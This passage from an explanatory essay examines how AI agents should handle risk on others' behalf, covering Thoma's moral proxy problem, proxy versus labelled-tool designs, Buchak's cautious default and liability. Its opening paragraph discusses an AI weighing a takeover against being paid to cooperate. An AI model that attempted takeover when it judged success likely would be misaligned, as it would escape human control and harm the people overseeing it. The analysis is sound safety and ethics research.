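The protection also depends on cooperation being the safer choice. If the AI thinks a takeover is more likely to succeed than people are to pay it, the same caution favours the takeover. Forethought accepts that this is true of extremely powerful AIs. It hopes that people can first pay weaker AIs, which are less sure of success, to reveal their goals and help with safety research.

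Forethought prefers this utility function to rules like Buchak's, partly because it fits expected utility theory. An AI that followed it would therefore not share cautious Rob's reason for avoiding free information. It also wouldn't become bolder as its payments added up, because its preferences between gambles wouldn't depend on its wealth.

*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) tested twelve sets of written principles meant to make models risk-averse and found that training on them also made the models favour short-term reward more. It advises against using such training as a safety measure until researchers understand its side effects. If a model that favours short-term reward also plans less far ahead, by the reasoning of Jarne Ornia and colleagues it could become more willing to gamble when its resources run low.

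## Whose risk attitude should the machine follow?

Most of the examples so far have had one overseer, who gives the orders, takes the gains and bears the losses. In practice these roles often fall to different people. In the pension-fund scenario described earlier, a manager gives the orders, but retired teachers bear the losses if the gamble fails. A developer decides how the software treats risk, and a regulator may restrict that decision. Each of these people may want a different amount of risk.

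If an artificial agent bears no moral responsibility itself, it acts on behalf of some human, and it is often unclear which one. Thoma calls this the moral proxy problem. The agent could act for the person who would otherwise have made each decision, such as the owner of a self-driving car, or for a designer or regulator, who controls the behaviour of many machines at once. Thoma argues that these two answers call for different attitudes to risk.

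### One choice or a hundred

Standard design methods make a machine risk-neutral about its goals. Thoma tests this against single choices, such as the earlier rescue-centre example. The centre can send its team to one accident and save one person for certain, or to another and gamble on saving three. Even if the gamble had a 50% chance of success instead of 34%, and so saved 1.5 lives on average, many people would reasonably choose the safe option after careful thought. Thoma argues that a machine standing in for such a person should follow their considered judgement, so it must be able to be risk-averse.

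A designer faces a different decision, because the same program may make this choice a hundred times. If it always takes the safe option, it saves 100 people. If it always gambles, it saves 150 on average, and the chance of saving fewer than 100 is below 0.5%. Always taking the safe option looks unreasonable even to a cautious designer. A machine that acts for the designer should therefore be risk-neutral in each choice.

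The running gamble, which fails 40% of the time when taken once, changes in the same way. A hundred independent instances gain 2,800 on average, with a standard deviation of about 880. The total is a loss only if 44 or fewer succeed, which has about a 0.1% chance of happening. Even a loss-averse designer who cares about the total would accept the hundred gambles, as with the series of ten described earlier.

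Designers can take a side on whose risk attitude a machine should follow without noticing. Thoma gives the example of MIT's Moral Machine, a website that collected people's answers to crash dilemmas between 2016 and 2020, in the hope of informing the design of self-driving cars. Asking what one car should do in one crash treats the car as a stand-in for its driver. A programmer who maximizes expected value tacitly adopts the designer's perspective instead.

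In some cases the two perspectives lead to the same policy. If car owners could choose how their cars behave in a crash, each might pick a selfish setting, even though all of them would prefer everyone to pick a considerate one. Owners then have their own reasons to accept a common rule. The rescue centre and the running gamble are different because what other machines do doesn't affect the odds or stakes a cautious user faces, so a risk-neutral rule gives that user a gamble they would refuse.

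### Testing the argument from large numbers

The argument holds only if the gamble is repeated enough times, and the number required depends on how much better the gamble is on average than the safe option. With the original 34% chance of saving three people, the rescue gamble is only slightly better. Over a hundred rescues, the gambling policy still has about a 46% chance of saving fewer people than the safe one. Bringing that chance down to 1% would take roughly 27,000 rescues.

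It also needs the risks to be independent, as Thoma assumes. If all hundred gambles depend on the same event, such as a market crash, there is a 40% chance of losing 8,000. Even a correlation of 0.1 between each pair of gambles raises the standard deviation of the total to about 2,900 and the chance of an overall loss to about 17%, using a bell-curve approximation. Adding more gambles never brings that chance much below 16%.

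Machines that run the same software are especially likely to fail together. If the program estimates the chance of success at 60% when it is really 40%, every copy makes the same mistake. A hundred gambles then lose 800 on average, with about an 82% chance of an overall loss, and more gambles make that loss more likely. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite the flash crashes in markets dominated by high-frequency trading as a sign of the damage that fast, numerous and correlated systems can do.

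Ruinous losses are another exception, because someone who can't afford to continue never reaches the long-run average. A user with only 100 has a 40% chance of losing the first gamble, which leaves 20, too little to cover another loss. Counting later losing runs, the user has about a 59% chance of eventually having to stop, even though every gamble is favourable.

The most serious problem arises when the gains and losses fall on different people. If a hundred users take the running gamble once each, about 60 gain 100 and about 40 lose 80. The group gains 2,800 on average, but no single user receives that total. If all of them have λ = 2.25, each values the gamble at −12, so together they are 1,200 worse off by their own standards. If the designer pooled the results, each user would receive 28 on average, with a standard deviation of about 9, which almost anyone would accept. Risk neutrality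 is therefore much easier to defend for a company trading with its own money, or for users who share their results, than for users who each bear their own gains and losses.

When lives are at stake, the people exposed to the risk may favour risk neutrality for a simpler reason. Someone caught in one of the two accidents will either survive or not, and attitudes to risk make no difference when there are only two possible results. Suppose the first accident has one victim and the second has three, and a person is equally likely to be any of the four. The safe option gives that person a 25% chance of rescue, and the gamble gives them 37.5%. However cautious they are, they should want the rescue centre to gamble, even if there is only one rescue rather than a hundred.

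But this reasoning requires that people could be in any of the positions. In another of Thoma's examples, a self-driving car can stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing someone stumbling at the roadside, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing both people in another car. Over 100,000 such incidents, always changing lanes would kill 200 people on average instead of 300, with only about a 0.7% chance of more than 250 deaths. But it would also shift deaths from pedestrians to passengers, and some people walk much more than they drive. Thoma deliberately sets aside how a policy distributes risk, but a regulator would have to consider it.

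### A copy of the user or a tool with a label

Clatterbuck and colleagues frame the question as a choice between two designs. A proxy agent represents one user and copies that user's attitude to risk. An off-the-shelf tool has a level of risk that its developer sets and discloses, and users choose the tool that suits them.

The second design is modelled on the choice of investment funds in a workplace pension. The US broker Charles Schwab, for instance, gave figures for three portfolios from 1970 to 2014. The conservative one returned 8.1% a year with a maximum loss of 14%, and the aggressive one returned 10% a year with a maximum loss of 44%. Experts had limited the range, so none of the three was all stocks or all bonds. A travel assistant could come with similar figures, such as how many flights its users miss and how long they wait in airports.

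People's reasons for caring about risk partly determine which design respects the user more. Suppose an adviser gambles a cautious client's savings without asking and wins. The client has lost nothing if their caution was only a strategy for getting money, but if they also cared about not being exposed to the risk, the adviser has taken something from them despite the profit. The first view allows a tool with its own level of risk, while the second favours a proxy.

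*Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) examines the same distinction using the example of a patient who must choose between losing two years of life for certain and a 10% chance of losing 18. If caution is only a strategy, a doctor who picks the gamble for a cautious patient is still pursuing what the patient wants, which is more years of life. Respect for the patient's autonomy might still be a reason to follow their attitude, but according to the paper it is doubtful that this holds generally, since a cautious person may be happy for someone more daring to act for them.

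The case for a proxy is clearest when the agent speaks for the user. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe an assistant that sends emails and arranges meetings, perhaps without revealing that it is an AI. If it takes risks that its user never would, it misrepresents that person to others.

Liability gives developers a reason to keep some control, though the law is unsettled. A Canadian tribunal made Air Canada honour a refund its chatbot promised, while a US car dealership did not have to honour its chatbot's offer of a new car for $1. Clatterbuck and colleagues, whose work OpenAI funded, argue that developers share moral responsibility for what their agents do. If a tool has a published record, users who choose it knowingly take on part of that responsibility. A very accurate proxy might reduce the developer's legal liability, but the developer would still have built something that lets reckless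 people act more effectively.

Thoma's argument makes it harder to share responsibility in this way. If cars copy their cautious owners and more people die in total, it seems unfair to blame the designer for the total. It seems just as unfair to blame an owner when a risk-neutral car gambles and saves nobody, if the owner would have chosen differently. Most cars will never meet such a situation, so it is partly a matter of luck which owners face blame. Thoma reports an argument that all users of the technology should therefore share the blame, rather than only the unlucky owners.

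The risk of harm to others is a reason to limit both designs, especially the proxy. A car that copies an owner who hates being late might drive 30 miles an hour over the limit. Agents that take large risks can also affect people without causing an accident. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare this to fast traffic, in which cautious drivers have to speed up because driving slowly has become dangerous. If many trading or purchasing agents take more risk than most people would, cautious people may have to do the same to keep up.

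Clatterbuck and colleagues list seven degrees of developer control, from copying the user's attitude to risk exactly to setting one fixed attitude for everybody. Designers can also choose options in between, such as copying the user's attitude within guardrails, setting a default that adapts partway to the user, or making a tool more cautious in some areas than in others.

### Choosing for someone whose attitude is unknown

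A default has to suit people the developer has never met. In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, Buchak (2019) proposes that when we choose for someone, we should use their attitude to risk if we know it, and otherwise assume that they are as risk-averse as a reasonable person could be. Then nobody can fairly complain that we took too much risk on their behalf.

In her example, a driver finds that the back seatbelts in a carpool don't work. The driver would need the passengers' permission to set off anyway, but not to repair the belts and arrive late, even if all the passengers would have preferred to take the risk.

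Buchak tentatively suggests that giving the worse half of the possibilities about five times the weight of the better half is close to the reasonable limit, so she does not mean that we should think only about the worst case. One risk function that gives these weights is r(p) = p^2.5. Under this function, the running gamble is worth about −30, so an assistant with this default would refuse it. The assistant would accept the same stakes if the chance of success were above 72%, compared with 44% for a risk-neutral assistant.

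Buchak agrees with Thoma that repetition matters. When a gamble recurs many times, people with different attitudes to risk mostly make the same choice, so the rule matters most for one-off decisions that could turn out terribly. In her simplified model of climate policy, a lax policy gives future people a 5% chance of a catastrophe worth −10,000 and otherwise leaves them with 500. A strict policy cuts the chance to 1% but otherwise leaves them with 0. The lax policy is better on average, at −25 compared with −100. With the risk function r(p) = p², the strict policy is better, at about −199 compared with −524. We can't ask future people which they prefer, so Buchak thinks we should assume they are cautious.

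Critics question why too much caution should be easier to excuse than too much boldness. Buchak admits that she can't explain the asymmetry and defends it as part of how we ordinarily judge such choices. Clatterbuck and colleagues reply that a client whose planner is too cautious does have a complaint, having lost a chance of something valuable. Treating that loss as less important than an equal loss of money already assumes risk aversion. The earlier comparison of fixed policies supports them, since never proposing the example gamble left a mixed group of users worse off than always taking it.

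Caution may be especially harmful to people who have little. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* describes an argument that a gamble can be the right choice for someone in a desperate position if it is their only chance of a minimally decent life. It also cites the opposite view, that vulnerable people need the most protection from risk. Both could be right in different cases. Someone who needs a large sum for an operation gets little benefit from a small sure gain. But someone who can only just pay the rent has good reason to avoid any loss.

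Another proposal is to assume that a stranger has a typical attitude to risk. Buchak is unsure about this but says that her rule allows it where we can infer from the information what the person would accept. We often can't infer this from survey averages. In the survey of US adults described earlier, about half were loss tolerant, so the result is little help in predicting the next user's attitude.

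A uniform cautious default can also go against what everyone wants. If every user has λ = 1, it still refuses a gamble that all of them would take. *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* makes a related objection to Buchak's theory of how to distribute benefits across a society, which also relies on risk-averse choice. It argues that the theory can recommend choices that go against the unanimous preferences of rational people.

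Buchak (2026) developed the idea further in a talk, arguing that choosing for another person under risk is closely connected to distributing benefits and burdens among people. An earlier version treats a person's possible futures as if they were different people and gives priority to the worst off. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* objects that this would justify choosing cautiously even for someone we know to be bold, which Buchak's own rule forbids.

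### Options for a policy

When users bear the results themselves, the best-supported option is to let them set the agent's risk attitude. Reasonable people disagree about risk, and Thoma notes that companies and governments can stay neutral in such disagreements by letting people decide for themselves. The setting also lets users choose an agent that is bolder than they are. A designer who offers it has to accept a lower total, because each cautious user who turns down the gamble in the running example gives up 28 on average.

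Users can't consent to risks on other people's behalf, so someone else has to set limits on those risks. A car owner could decide how early to leave for the airport, but not how much danger the car poses to pedestrians. Within these limits, a risk-neutral rule about lives is reasonable if the risks are independent and no group always fares worse. Limits also concentrate power, since a few companies may end up making decisions that millions of people used to make. Clatterbuck and colleagues worry that such systems will escape democratic oversight, which is a reason to have regulators rather than developers set the most important limits.

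Buchak's argument supports a cautious default for users who haven't chosen a setting. It is most convincing when the decision is a one-off, the possible loss is severe and the machine can't reach the user. It is much weaker for small, favourable bets that the same user will face many times. An assistant that refused them all would give up a nearly certain overall gain, and few users would want that.

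If the machine can reach the user, it should ask before taking a risk. A carpool driver may set off with broken seatbelts once every passenger has agreed. In the same way, a cautious default limits what the machine does without permission, but gives it no reason to withhold a risky option from the user. The off-switch argument also supports asking, because it lets users accept or refuse the risk according to how cautious they are.

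A user who is asked to approve an agent's plan needs enough time and information to make a real decision. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before it struck and killed a pedestrian, and prosecutors charged only the test driver. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that developers may be tempted to escape liability by asking users to approve an agent's plans at the last second. An agent that can't give its user time to think should follow the setting the user chose in advance or, if there isn't one, the cautious default.
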